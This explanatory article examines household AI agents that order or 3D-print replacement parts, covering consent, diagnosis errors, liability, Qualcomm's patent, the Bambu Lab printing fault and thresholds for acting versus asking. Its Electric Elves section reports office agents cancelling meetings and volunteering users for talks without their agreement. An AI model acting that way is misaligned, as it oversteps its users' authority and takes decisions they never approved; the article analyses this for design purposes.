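# AI agents that order replacements and reprint parts: authorisation, consent and the correction of mistakes

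## What replacement-buying agents are and what counts as consent

A replacement-buying agent is software that obtains a new supply or part for its user when the old one runs out or wears out. It is called an agent because it chooses and carries out actions for a person without step-by-step direction. It can search for a product, place an order, pay, or send a file to a 3D printer. Often the user gives only a standing instruction, such as "keep me stocked", which is meant to cover many later actions. A particular purchase may happen months later, and the user may be asleep or abroad at the time. This makes it harder to tell whether the user agreed to the purchase than if they had pressed a "buy" button.

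The example throughout is a homeowner who has given an agent a payment card, access to a 3D printer and the instruction "replace parts when they wear out". A shelf in the refrigerator door has begun to sag. The plastic bracket that holds it up may be worn, or the shelf may be holding too many bottles. The agent could order the manufacturer's bracket, order a cheaper copy, print one from a design file, ask the homeowner, or do nothing.

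### From reorder rules to standing instructions

Appliances could order their own supplies before language models could act on an instruction. In spring 2015 Amazon introduced the Dash Button, a small adhesive button that reordered one product when someone pressed it. It also introduced the Dash Replenishment Service, which manufacturers could build into a machine so that a sensor reading triggered the order. The first products arrived in January 2016, as Higginbotham reported in *Amazon Expands its Smart Reordering Service* (2016): Brother printers that ordered ink, a GE washing machine that ordered detergent and a blood glucose monitor. When the device detected a low supply, the customer received an email and had 24 hours to cancel.

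The owner of a printer that reordered its own ink from Amazon had agreed to something fairly narrow. The printer could buy ink when the reading was low, at whatever price Amazon was charging that day. Even a rule this simple could misfire, because a low reading does not always mean the owner needs more. Popular Science's *This Fall, Your Appliances May Reorder Their Own Supplies From Amazon* raised the case of a refrigerator that orders a week's groceries while the family is on holiday.

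The World Economic Forum's *What happens when household appliances go shopping?* (2015) speculated that appliances might one day order parts after a breakdown and notify the nearest repairman. Parts are harder to reorder automatically than ink, because a sensor can measure how much ink is left and the manufacturer knows in advance which cartridge fits. A shelf bracket has no sensor, and deciding whether it is worn takes judgement.

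Language-model agents fill that gap by interpreting words and evidence. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) lists "replace these when they wear out" among the instructions that users increasingly give agents along with a payment method. Nearly every word of the household's version needs interpretation. The agent must decide whether a water filter is a part, whether a sagging bracket is worn out or has to break first, and whether a printed copy counts as a replacement. Engineers settled questions of this kind for Dash Replenishment when they designed the machine, whereas the household's agent settles them at the moment of purchase, and the owner may never learn how.

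### What agents can complete at the end of 2026

OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let US users buy products without leaving ChatGPT, lasted about five months. It launched in September 2025, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025), and Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to 4 March 2026. ChatGPT would instead send shoppers to a connected outside app to enter their payment details and finish the purchase, Landymore reported in Futurism, citing The Information. Shimizu and colleagues describe uptake of checkout on such platforms as limited, and add that agents still complete only a fraction of realistic web transactions in tests.

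At a conference panel in June 2026, the technology researcher Matt Maher said that a customer could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). He blamed security protocols, missing standards and retailers that block outside agents.

Several companies have since tried again. Meta released a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI released always-on agents called dots the same month. Anthropic followed in October with a preview of Claude Duet, which can buy online with the user's approval. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September, while Walmart announced "Agent Profiles" on 21 October, for release within a month, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. A Walmart customer would register each agent separately and then either approve every purchase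 or set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, within which the agent could buy alone. The customer could also revoke the agent's access at any time, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Walmart reserves the right to ask for further approval even for purchases below the limit, according to the Polish trade report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*.

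OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a follow-up to Instant Checkout that requires a security check for every purchase and keeps the card number from the agent. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves with a face scan or fingerprint. The wallet works only through dots, and at first only for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and advance approval for specific products later, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Merchants' fraud filters may still block an approved purchase, as Pogorelec notes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).

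Actual use looks small. DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, The Indian Express writes. The market researcher eMarketer, cited in *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, expects agents to complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026 and only $1.76 billion in 2028. The same article gives a forecast of more than $1 trillion for all US retail sales in November and December alone. Muse's 10 million downloads show that people are curious about personal agents, but downloads don't measure how many purchases agents make without anyone checking them.

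The household in the example therefore wants somewhat more than the market currently offers. Among these products, Walmart's spending limit is closest to what the owner wants, but it helps only if Walmart sells the bracket. Printing is easier in one respect, because no retailer or fraud filter can block the agent.

### Preference, credential authority, consent and legal authority

Preference, credential authority, consent and legal authority can each make it seem that an agent is allowed to replace a bracket. Preference means the owner would like a new one. Credential authority means the agent has a working card token or printer login, so it is technically able to go ahead. Consent means the owner has agreed to the replacement. Legal authority means a court or card issuer would treat the order as the owner's own. Any of these can be true while another is false.

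Suppose the owner has complained for months that the bracket is flimsy, and the agent finds a sturdier one at a good price. The owner would be pleased to have it but has not consented to the purchase, because the instruction covers parts that wear out and this would be an upgrade to a sound part.

Shimizu and colleagues build their work on this gap. They write φ for how well a product fits a user's preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1, and π for the furthest step an agent may appropriately take without asking. A high φ can occur with a low π, for example, when the bracket is exactly right but the evidence of wear is poor or the sale is final. They hold credential authority fixed, so that the agent's ability to pay does not decide how far it may go, and they compare how far models go with how far people would let them. Their π is still not quite consent, because consent requires that the owner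 did agree. It concerns what a person would allow, which an agent could estimate correctly even if nobody had asked the owner.

An instruction can also cover orders the owner doesn't want. The owner may have agreed to the replacement of all worn refrigerator parts and then, a year later, decided to sell the refrigerator. An order for a bracket is still within the instruction, but the owner doesn't want it. Agreement to a class of actions will always include some that the person would have declined individually, which is one drawback of not having to decide each time.

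An agent's payment credentials can easily keep working after the owner withdraws consent. If the owner tells the agent on Monday to stop buying parts, the card token will still work on Tuesday unless someone cancels it. A second program that holds the same token may never receive the instruction. Consent can also exist without the ability to buy, as in Amazon's treatment of Muse, where a user could agree to the purchase and have a valid card but the agent still could not complete the order. Payment companies are trying to link credentials to consent with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user authorised, but an ordinary saved card carries no such record.

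Legal authority is the least settled of the four. Kahn reports that Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a company that connects financial data, told the June panel that "liability is wide open right now". She said companies were negotiating it between themselves, with no standard for an agent that buys something the user did not intend. Maher expected large companies to protect themselves through their terms and conditions. If those terms made account holders liable for every order placed with their credentials, and a court upheld them, the owner could owe money for a bracket they never agreed to buy. Consent can also exist without legal authority. A fourteen-year-old who runs the household's agent may knowingly approve the order, but many legal systems would let a minor withdraw from the contract.

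A workable definition of consent is the user's own agreement to an action, or to a defined class of actions, given with knowledge of what it covers and open to withdrawal. The instruction "Replace parts when they wear out" partly meets this definition. It comes from the owner, and it plainly covers ordering a cheap bracket from the manufacturer after the old one has snapped. But the owner may not have realised that the agent would choose between buying and printing, or that a sagging shelf might be enough to trigger a replacement. The further the agent has to stretch the instruction, the weaker the claim that the owner agreed to the result, even if the payment card is valid.

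### How far the agent goes before the user can intervene

Consent can also come at different moments. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT technical report on remotely operated underwater machines. At the lowest level a human makes every decision, and at the highest the computer acts and decides whether to tell anyone. Four steps on this scale cover most of what a purchasing agent might do.

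| Step | With the refrigerator bracket | A comparable product |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | The agent names a suitable bracket and the owner orders it | ChatGPT after OpenAI removed Instant Checkout |
| Act after approval | The agent prepares the order and waits for the owner's confirmation | ChatGPT Wallet, Claude Duet |
| Act unless vetoed | The agent announces the order and proceeds if the owner does not cancel in time | Dash Replenishment, with its 24 hours |
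| Act and report afterwards | The agent buys the bracket and the owner sees it in the purchase history | A Walmart Agent Profile with a spending limit |

Approval before the agent acts gives the clearest consent, because the owner can see the actual item, price and seller, but it also brings back much of the work the owner hoped to hand over. A veto is a stranger arrangement because it treats silence as agreement. This is defensible if the owner accepted the arrangement beforehand and the notice arrives in time for them to object. It is much less defensible if the agent adopts a veto period on its own initiative and sends the notice while the owner is on a long flight. If the agent reports only after acting, consent depends entirely on the original instruction, and the owner's next chance to object is to cancel the order or return the item.

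The scale measures when the owner can step in, but gives little indication of how much the agent decides. Dash Replenishment ranked fairly high on it but chose almost nothing, because the product and the trigger were fixed. An agent with a $100 limit might choose the part, the seller and when to buy. Two systems on the same step can therefore need very different amounts of prior agreement. Shimizu and colleagues use a coarser version with three answers (don't buy, confirm first, buy automatically), which leaves out the veto.

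### How many people would let an agent buy

Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would allow an autonomous purchase. They took the figures from a news article, but the original source is the consultancy Accenture. Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Talk to my AI agent*. Accenture ran the survey online in 16 countries from 7 to 22 January 2026, with what it calls a representative sample. It found that 74% would have an agent carry out specific tasks strictly on instruction, 32% would let it choose a product within limits such as a budget but would check the choice before approving payment, and 9% would let it start and complete purchases on its own.

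The report also has a second 74% figure, the share of people who would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. It is easy to confuse with the 74% about tasks and hard to reconcile with the 9%. Accenture advises consumer brands and retailers on AI and urges them in the report to prepare quickly for a shift to agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that consumers are ready. The low figure for autonomous purchase is perhaps more credible because it runs against that interest. All of these figures record what people said they would do, at a time when few of them could have tried it.

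Survey results depend a good deal on wording. *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reports that 31% of respondents to a survey by Okta, an identity-management company, said they were very or somewhat likely to let an agent complete a purchase without a check. That is more than three times Accenture's figure, although 41% of Okta's respondents ruled the idea out altogether. Gartner (2026), another advisory firm, reports that consumers want help comparing prices and narrowing choices but want to make the final decision themselves. Most people in these surveys want to stay in charge of the purchase itself, but the size of the minority that would let an agent buy without a check remains unclear.

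It is also unclear which of Accenture's groups the refrigerator's owner would belong to. Wright and colleagues count "reordering" among the tasks that 74% would hand over on strict instruction, and a standing order for the same bracket whenever one breaks might qualify. An agent that judges the wear itself, chooses between buying and printing, and then pays is much closer to what 9% would accept. For routine replenishment (groceries, medicines and household products), 8.6% were open to autonomous purchase. The breakdown by purchase type did not include spare parts. However, 31% of respondents said that trying cheap, low-risk purchases first would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, and a shelf bracket is such a purchase.

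## How an agent concludes that something needs replacing or reprinting

Replacing a sound bracket is a mistake even if the purchase is cheap and well within the owner's spending limit. Before ordering anything, the agent has to diagnose the problem from evidence such as a sensor reading or a count of uses. It then has to judge whether the household needs a part, and choose between repairing, buying, printing and doing nothing. An error at one step usually carries through to the next, because each step relies on the result of the previous one.

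### From a reading to a need

A sensor can work as designed and still give misleading information about the appliance. *3D Printing of Spare Parts for Consumer Appliances* (2020), written by the law firm DLA Piper and the engineering consultancy Exponent for BEIS, then the UK's business department, describes a hypothetical tumble dryer whose door latch breaks, leaving a piece lodged in the catch. The dryer then registers the door as closed even when it is open. An agent that relied on this sensor would not detect the broken latch.

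Usage counts can mislead an agent because they measure use rather than wear. A water filter rated for six months may last longer in a house with clean water. If the owner changes the filter but forgets to reset the counter, the agent will treat the new filter as old.

Diagnosis is harder still, because a loose screw or too many bottles can make the refrigerator shelf sag just as a worn bracket does. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of agents in manufacturing, describes maintenance agents that combine vibration, sound, infrared and log data to find the root cause of a fault. The household's agent may have only one photograph of the shelf. If it replaces the bracket when the real cause is too many bottles, the new bracket will sag as well, and the agent may respond by ordering a third.

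Even a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the owner needs a new part. The owner may already have bought a bracket and left it in a drawer, or may be planning to get rid of the refrigerator next month. The refrigerator's sensors wouldn't reveal either fact. The agent might find a receipt in the owner's email or a delivery date for a new refrigerator in the calendar, but only if it has access to them and looks.

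### How often an alarm is genuine

False alarms can outnumber genuine ones even when the sensor is fairly good. Suppose that 1% of parts are worn in a given week, and that the sensor catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of sound parts. Out of 10,000 parts, 100 are worn and the sensor flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 sound ones. That makes 293 alarms, of which 95 are genuine:

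P(worn | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0095 / 0.0293 ≈ 0.32

About 32% of the alarms are genuine, even though the sensor classifies the great majority of parts correctly. Sound parts are so much more common than worn ones that a 2% false-alarm rate among them produces more alarms than all the worn parts do. Halving that rate would raise the genuine share only to 49%.

The rates here are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how common wear is. If 10% of parts are worn, 84% of the same sensor's alarms are correct. Usage counts are therefore useful even though they are crude, because an alarm about a ten-year-old bracket is more likely to be correct than the same alarm about one fitted last month.

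A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the sensor's. Suppose the agent also examines a photograph, with the same error rates, and acts only when both checks point to wear. About 96% of the parts that fail both checks will be worn, but the agent will miss roughly 10% of worn parts instead of 5%. Reading the same sensor twice would not achieve this, because if heavy bottles caused the first alarm, they will probably cause the second. The photograph's errors may not be independent either, since the agent might mistake a shelf sagging under the bottles for a worn one.

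Errors also accumulate. If a sound part has a 2% chance of a false alarm each week, and the weeks are independent, it has about a 65% chance of at least one in a year. When an agent responds by replacing a sound shelf bracket, the old one goes in the bin and nobody examines it, so the evidence of the mistake is lost. The owner sees a working shelf and may credit the agent with preventing a failure.

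A one-in-three chance that a bracket is worn is ample reason for an agent to inspect it, but a weak reason to order a replacement that can't be returned. The agent should also consider how much of a burden it would be for the owner to be asked.

### Qualcomm's plan to print parts before they fail

The chipmaker Qualcomm proposed automating nearly the whole process in *Determining Items to Build Based on an Internet of Things (IoT) Network*, a patent application that dates back to a provisional filing in February 2013. The application describes a "supervisor device" that keeps an inventory of the things in a home. The device looks for broken items, predicts which others are likely to break within a certain time, and checks the owner's calendar for events that will require more of something, such as plates for a dinner party.

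Once the device finds a need, it looks for a design file and a licence to use it, first in the household's own store and then in an outside one. It then schedules the print, putting a replacement for a broken air-conditioner part ahead of one for a part that may fail later, and may run a job overnight. When the printer finishes, the device adds the new item to the inventory and may notify the user.

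The agent consults the user earlier if the file or licence is unavailable, or if the job breaks a condition the user has set. In Qualcomm's example, an owner has set a $5 limit for remaking a mug and the licence and material cost $7, so the device proposes an alternative and waits for an answer. It does the same if the designer has withdrawn the file because of a defect and wants people to use a corrected version. Checking for withdrawn files would be valuable for any agent that keeps old designs.

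However, the "rights" that the device must obtain are the designer's. The owner's consent consists mainly of a price limit and similar criteria. With a $5 limit, the device could go ahead with a bracket that costs $3 to print even if the refrigerator was about to be removed from the house. It offers similar designs and equivalent brands as alternatives, but not the options of repairing the old part or leaving it alone.

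Prediction adds a further difficulty, because the owner cannot confirm a fault that hasn't happened yet. Early replacement may still make sense where a failure would cause damage. The trade-press article *Qualcomm Patent Hints at a World Where Things Are Fixed* describes a lawn sprinkler that predicts its own failure before it floods the yard. A door shelf that sags for a week while a bracket is in the post does much less harm, so the household loses little by waiting for the bracket to crack. Qualcomm's patent application describes a design, and an applicant does not have to build the system or measure how often its predictions are right.

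### What printing adds to the decision

Printing is most attractive when the original part is unavailable. BEIS describes a Panasonic bread maker whose ceramic bobbin broke during a house move. The bobbin held the heating element away from the metal wall, and without it the $200 machine was unsafe to use. A spare would have cost about $5, but Panasonic no longer made it. The owner drew a copy with free design software and paid the printing service Shapeways $14.12 to make it. The case for printing the refrigerator bracket is weaker if the manufacturer still has it in stock.

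Anyone who wants to print a part first needs a design file. Some companies have supplied them, such as the French retailer Boulanger, which launched a platform where people could download printable parts for specific products. Whirlpool was more cautious and had a contractor assess 150 parts from its catalogue. A push button was the first to pass every internal check. Without an official file, someone has to measure the old part and guess the rest. The bread maker's owner made his copy wider than the original to suit the printing service, then found that an unexpected glaze had narrowed the screw hole. He drilled it out and adjusted the public version of the file by a best guess. An agent that later found this file online could easily treat it as a proven design.

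An agent may be able to download a file that the household has no right to print. BEIS left intellectual property law out of its legal analysis, but its literature review quotes researchers who thought it unclear whether copying a part for repair is legal.

Problems with material and strength are less visible. Most home printers build a part from layers of melted plastic, and the bond between layers can be much weaker than the plastic itself. The same design may be strong or weak depending on the print settings and the part's orientation during printing. A bracket in a refrigerator door carries a constant load in a cold, damp place and takes a knock each time someone shuts the door.

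In BEIS's tumble-dryer case, an installer prints a new latch at home. He knows it should resist fire and chooses a fire-resistant version of polylactic acid, a common printing plastic, because he has some to hand. He overlooks that it weakens under repeated stress in humid air. The latch fits and works, but fails after 18 months. A child climbs into the running dryer and loses an arm. An agent that chose whatever plastic was already in the printer could make the same error.

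In the other two cases, the part also seemed fine at first. A printed water connector for a washing machine fits perfectly but floods the kitchen two years later. The real bread maker baked a loaf without incident, but in the report's hypothetical accident, cracks from the drilling spread until the bobbin fails and the house catches fire. All three accidents are invented, so they show how a printed part could fail but not how often that happens. They are still a good reason not to treat a finished print, or even a successful first week, as proof that the part is sound.

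Exponent also sent a questionnaire to 19 organisations and individuals in the appliance and printing industries and received 11 replies. Seven respondents thought printed parts raised about the same safety concerns as conventional ones, and four thought they raised more. Those seven assumed reputable manufacturers, approved materials and a suitable qualification process. A homeowner's agent that picks a file and a plastic for itself meets none of those conditions. Eight of the 11 had no experience of printing replacement parts for consumer products, so the replies are mostly informed opinion.

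A sensible agent would treat parts differently according to what happens when they fail. A broken refrigerator shelf bracket might drop a bottle on someone's foot, but a faulty part that carries current or sits close to heat could start a fire. The instruction "replace parts when they wear out" doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Who is responsible for an unauthorised part

An unauthorised part is one made without the appliance manufacturer's approval of the process, printer, material and operator. BEIS found no law specific to 3D printing in the UK or the other jurisdictions it examined. General rules on product safety and sales apply, so responsibility depends on who made the part and what they knew about its use. The table gives the UK position as of July 2019.

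| How the household gets the part | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The owner prints and fits it | The product-safety and sales laws that BEIS lists place no duties on the owner as maker or installer |
| A print service makes it from the owner's file | The service must supply a sound part, but does not answer for its use in an appliance that it neither knew of nor could reasonably foresee |
| A business sells it for that appliance | The seller must supply a part of satisfactory quality that is fit for that use |
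| A professional prints and fits it | The professional has the seller's duties and must also work with reasonable care and skill |

A business that makes a defective part is also liable for injuries the part causes, and for damage to private property above £275. It is less clear whether someone who supplies only the design file is liable, because the law often doesn't settle whether a file counts as a product.

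An owner who prints at home does not have these duties, but also has no seller to claim against and nobody to return the part to. The owner may still be liable where the table lists no duties, because BEIS excluded claims between private individuals from its analysis, such as one by a friend who is injured while visiting the house. BEIS found that a consumer in the United States who fits a printed part owes a common-law duty of reasonable care.

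What an agent puts in an order could affect who bears the loss if the part fails. If it sends a print service a file and the word "nylon", the service has little reason to know that the bracket will hold up a shelf loaded with glass. If it names the refrigerator and the load, and the service accepts the order on that basis, the owner has a better claim if the bracket fails. The claim could still be hard to prove after a year or two, as BEIS notes for both the latch and the water connector.

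### The Bambu Lab incident of August 2023

A home 3D printer has hot, moving parts and can start when nobody is watching. On 15 August 2023, some Bambu Lab printers began jobs that their owners had not requested at the time. Landymore reports in *3D Printers Go Rogue, Start Printing While Owners Are Asleep* that many owners woke to find them running.

Bambu Lab's *Initial Investigation in the Bambu Cloud Temporary Outage* (2023) reported two periods of disruption, from 10:03 to 11:10 and from 12:11 to 12:23 UTC. The company's provisional explanation was that its cloud service had received no confirmation of jobs the printers had finished, so it sent them again. Some confused users had also sent jobs again by hand.

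Three days later, Bambu Lab's *Update for Cloud Downtime* (2023) traced the fault to software that passed messages between the cloud and the printers. One connection timed out. The software wrongly reported that it had reconnected, and print commands accumulated behind the broken link. When the connection failed again, the service detected the failure and reconnected properly. It then sent the whole backlog, and idle printers began to print. Bambu Studio, the company's desktop program, had also repeated print requests automatically, which overloaded another part of the service.

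Some printers produced a usable second copy of the owner's last job. Others started with a finished object still on the plate, and the print head struck it. Fabbaloo's *Unintended Printathon* (2023) reported that some machines were believed to be permanently damaged, and Landymore lists nozzles and printing surfaces among the damaged parts. *Did your 3D printer start printing all on its own?* (Hughes, 2023) reported that the affected models included the X1C and P1P. Landymore repeated The Verge's warning that 3D printers are a potential fire hazard, but described no injuries. Neither of Bambu Lab's posts gives the number of printers involved.

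Bambu Lab apologised and accepted full responsibility. It offered to replace the filament that the unwanted jobs had used, and it offered owners of damaged printers repairs, spare parts and two extra spools. It also promised that printers would check the time on each request and discard outdated ones. Before each print, the X1 models, which have a laser sensor, would check the plate for a leftover object, while the P1 models would ask the owner to confirm that the plate was clear.

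This was a software fault, not an agent's decision, but it is relevant because an agent's instructions may pass through the same kind of queue. The backlog came from print requests on customers' own accounts, so checking the login alone would not have stopped the jobs. But by the time the jobs ran, the owner no longer wanted the object, already had it, or had left it on the plate.

An agent that orders a bracket and receives no reply could send the order again, leaving the household with two. If both requests carried the same unique order number, the seller could recognise the repeat and ignore it. An expiry time would stop a request from taking effect days later, when the owner may already have fixed the shelf. A printer's physical state also needs checking, because an idle printer may still have something on its plate. These measures would not correct a mistaken diagnosis, but they would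 keep it from leading to repeated orders or prints.

Bambu Lab's confirmation message for the P1 models is hard to combine with an agent that prints overnight, because somebody has to answer it. Owners can switch the check off, and those who want unattended printing have the strongest reason to do so.

### Agents that control printers or order parts

Since 2025 researchers have connected language models to most stages of printing, largely in demonstrations. *AgentsCAD* (2026) describes one agent that suggests changes to make a design easier to print and another that checks the resulting code. The two repeat this until the design is good enough. The paper also discusses LLM-3D Print, an earlier system by Jadhav and colleagues, in which a model checks camera images for defects after each layer. *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026) reports that a sample made with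 its system withstood five times the peak load of the same sample made without it. That is a maximum from compression tests, so a bracket made this way would not necessarily be five times as strong. *A Memory-Augmented LLM-Driven Method for Autonomous Merging of 3D Printing Work Orders* (2025) applies an agent to a production line. The agent reads the status of each printer and combines incoming jobs, and operators can step in.

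Owners of home printers can already use software such as Kiln (version 1.5.0, October 2026), which connects an agent to many common printers. Its maker advertises that it goes from intention to finished object with "zero human intervention", validating the file, checking that the printer is ready, starting the job and monitoring it. Kiln can also order a part from outside print services, so an agent could use it to compare printing at home with paying someone else. To start jobs on a Bambu printer, Kiln requires the owner to turn on a mode that works over the home network. Jobs then bypass Bambu's cloud queue, although Kiln has its own job queue.

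*Bambu Printer MCP*, an open-source connector, likewise lets the language model Claude prepare a file, upload it and start the print from a conversation. With OctoEverywhere's more limited *MCP Server For 3D Printing*, an agent can read the printer's status, look through its camera and pause, cancel or resume a job, but the announced commands do not include starting one. Owners can also disable the control commands. All three descriptions come from the people who offer the software, and they do not show whether many households let an agent print unattended.

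Work on agents that order spare parts comes mostly from industry. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, tested an agent on several years of work orders, alerts and anomalies for chillers, the machines that cool large buildings and industrial processes. The agent summarises the equipment's condition and recommends maintenance jobs to the people who decide. *Agentic AI Framework for Smart Inventory Replenishment* (2025) proposes agents that would forecast what a business will need, find suppliers, negotiate and carry out the order themselves.

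A company with a full record of work orders can at least check whether someone has already replaced a part, but few households keep such a record. A homeowner could still install Kiln today and tell a general-purpose agent to print whatever wears out. Kiln would check the file and the printer, but the agent might decide that a shelf bracket was worn from a single photograph of the sagging shelf.

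## How an agent should choose between acting, asking and waiting

An agent with a photograph of a sagging shelf and a working payment card can order a bracket, ask the owner, or leave the shelf alone for now. Decision theory compares these options by expected value. It weights the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses this method to decide when software should step in uninvited.

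LookOut, a test program at Microsoft Research, read whatever email a person had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. A purchasing agent has the same three choices, but a wrong part is much harder to send back than a wrong calendar entry is to delete.

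### Working out the thresholds

Horvitz starts with four outcomes. The user either wants the service or doesn't, and in each case the software either acts or doesn't. Each outcome is given a value, and the software uses the probability that the user wants the service to work out whether acting or not acting has the higher expected value.

Let p be the probability that the owner wants the agent to buy the bracket. Suppose buying it scores 20 points if the owner wants it and −30 if not, while not buying it scores −10 if the owner wants it and 0 if not. The scores are in points rather than dollars because they include the nuisance of a return as well as the money.

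Act: 20p − 30(1 − p)

Wait: −10p

The two are equal at p = 0.5, so an agent that could not ask should buy whenever it thinks the owner is more likely than not to want the bracket. Asking changes this a good deal. If a question costs the owner 3 points of attention and the owner always answers correctly, the agent buys every wanted bracket and no unwanted ones:

Ask: 20p − 3

Acting and asking both earn the 20 points when the owner wants the bracket, so they differ only in their losses. If an unwanted purchase loses L points and asking always loses c, then acting loses L(1 − p) on average. Acting is therefore at least as good as asking when p is at least 1 − c/L, which here is 1 − 3/30 = 0.9. Asking is better than waiting when 20p − 3 is greater than −10p, which is true when p is above 0.1. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

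The upper threshold does not depend on the 20 points that the purchase is worth, because the agent would also gain them by asking, provided the offer lasts until the owner replies. A low price is therefore no reason to skip the question. The cost of a mistake matters much more. If the sale is final and an unwanted purchase costs 300 points, the agent needs to be 99% sure before it buys without asking. The lower threshold stays at 0.1, because asking an owner who always answers correctly prevents the mistake, however much it would cost.

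LookOut's users could set the two thresholds themselves. This is simpler than assigning values to outcomes, but any threshold still implies a judgement about how bad those outcomes are. The rule "buy without asking if you're 95% sure" implies that a mistake is 20 times as bad as an interruption. That is cautious enough for the returnable bracket but too lax for the final sale, where a mistake is 100 times as bad as an interruption.

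The harm from a wrong choice also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help is worse when someone is absorbed in another task, and that failing to help is worse when they are in a hurry. If waking the owner at 3 a.m. counts as 9 points of harm, the range in which asking is best narrows to between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that was 75% sure would then buy the bracket in the night, although it would have asked at breakfast. It would be better to hold the question until then. Horvitz treats timing as part of the problem, and he recorded how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar so that LookOut could delay its offer until they were ready.

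An alarm like the one in the earlier example, which is genuine 32% of the time, is well inside the range where the agent should ask. If the owner wants a new bracket exactly when the old one is worn, asking is worth 3.4 points, waiting −3.2 and acting −14. But the agent may have an easier way to find out than asking the owner. With the independent photograph check described earlier, the probability of wear rises to 96% if the photograph agrees with the sensor and falls to about 2% if it doesn't. If the bracket is returnable, either result is enough for the agent to decide without asking. If the bracket is a final sale, 96% is still too low for the agent to order it without asking.

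### When the owner approves too readily

People do not always answer correctly. Suppose the owner approves every wanted purchase but also 40% of the unwanted ones, a rate that experiments on permission requests make plausible. Asking is then worth less, because some of the mistakes it was meant to prevent happen anyway:

Ask: 20p − 0.4 × 30(1 − p) − 3 = 32p − 15

For the returnable bracket, asking is now best only between about 36% and 83%. The 32% alarm falls just below this range. Asking about it would be worth −4.8 points and waiting −3.2, so the agent should leave the shelf alone or look for better evidence.

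| Type of sale | How the owner answers | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| Returnable (L = 30) | Always correctly | 0.10 and 0.90 |
| Returnable (L = 30) | Approves 40% of unwanted purchases | 0.36 and 0.83 |
| Final (L = 300) | Always correctly | 0.10 and 0.99 |
| Final (L = 300) | Approves 40% of unwanted purchases | 0.82 and 0.98 |

The largest change is for a final sale, where the bottom of the range rises from 0.10 to 0.82. If the owner tends to tap "approve", a confirmation request can cause a bad purchase even though it leaves the decision to the owner. The agent then needs to be fairly confident before it asks.

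The effect is less welcome at the top of the range. Asking protects a careless owner less, so the agent buys the returnable bracket without asking at 83% instead of 90%. If the owner approved 80% of unwanted purchases, asking would never be the best choice for this part. The arithmetic is correct, but a designer could equally conclude that the confirmation needs improving.

### Electric Elves and the unanswered question

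An owner on a long flight may not answer. LookOut treated silence as a no. It waited for a time that depended on how likely the person was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Electric Elves, a system of office agents at the University of Southern California, could make the decision itself if a person didn't answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the results.

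Each member of a research group had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch. The first version learned one set of rules for what to do and another for whether to ask first, both from the user's earlier answers. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no word from the absent user. The developers therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own.

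Once the system was running around the clock, Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It followed a learned rule correctly but did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

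The time limit failed because Friday learned almost nothing new from five minutes of silence. In the bracket example, an agent that gets no reply must again choose between acting and waiting, with the same p as before. It should buy the returnable bracket if p is above 0.5, but the final-sale bracket only if p is above 0.91. A rule to act after five minutes doesn't distinguish between the two.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with what they call transfer-of-control strategies. Such a strategy is a planned sequence of steps that passes the decision between user and agent, with steps in between that buy time. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again and only then decide for itself. It compares whole sequences before it starts, using four things:

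- how good the user's decision and its own are likely to be
- how likely the user is to reply by a given time
- what each minute of delay costs the group
- what a postponement costs

For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers' model gave a value of 14.8 to deciding alone, −277 to waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 to asking, then deciding alone if no answer came. These are calculations from estimated costs, not measurements.

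Planning ahead also dealt with the 50 delays, because one long postponement now scored better than many short ones. The designers also made a fourth postponement of the same meeting effectively impossible. Users could add their own prohibitions, and some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The researchers report that the new version never repeated the serious mistakes, although it sometimes handed over a decision a few minutes too early. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since the users were the developers' own research group and nobody ran the two versions side by side. Some users also adapted to the agents by arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

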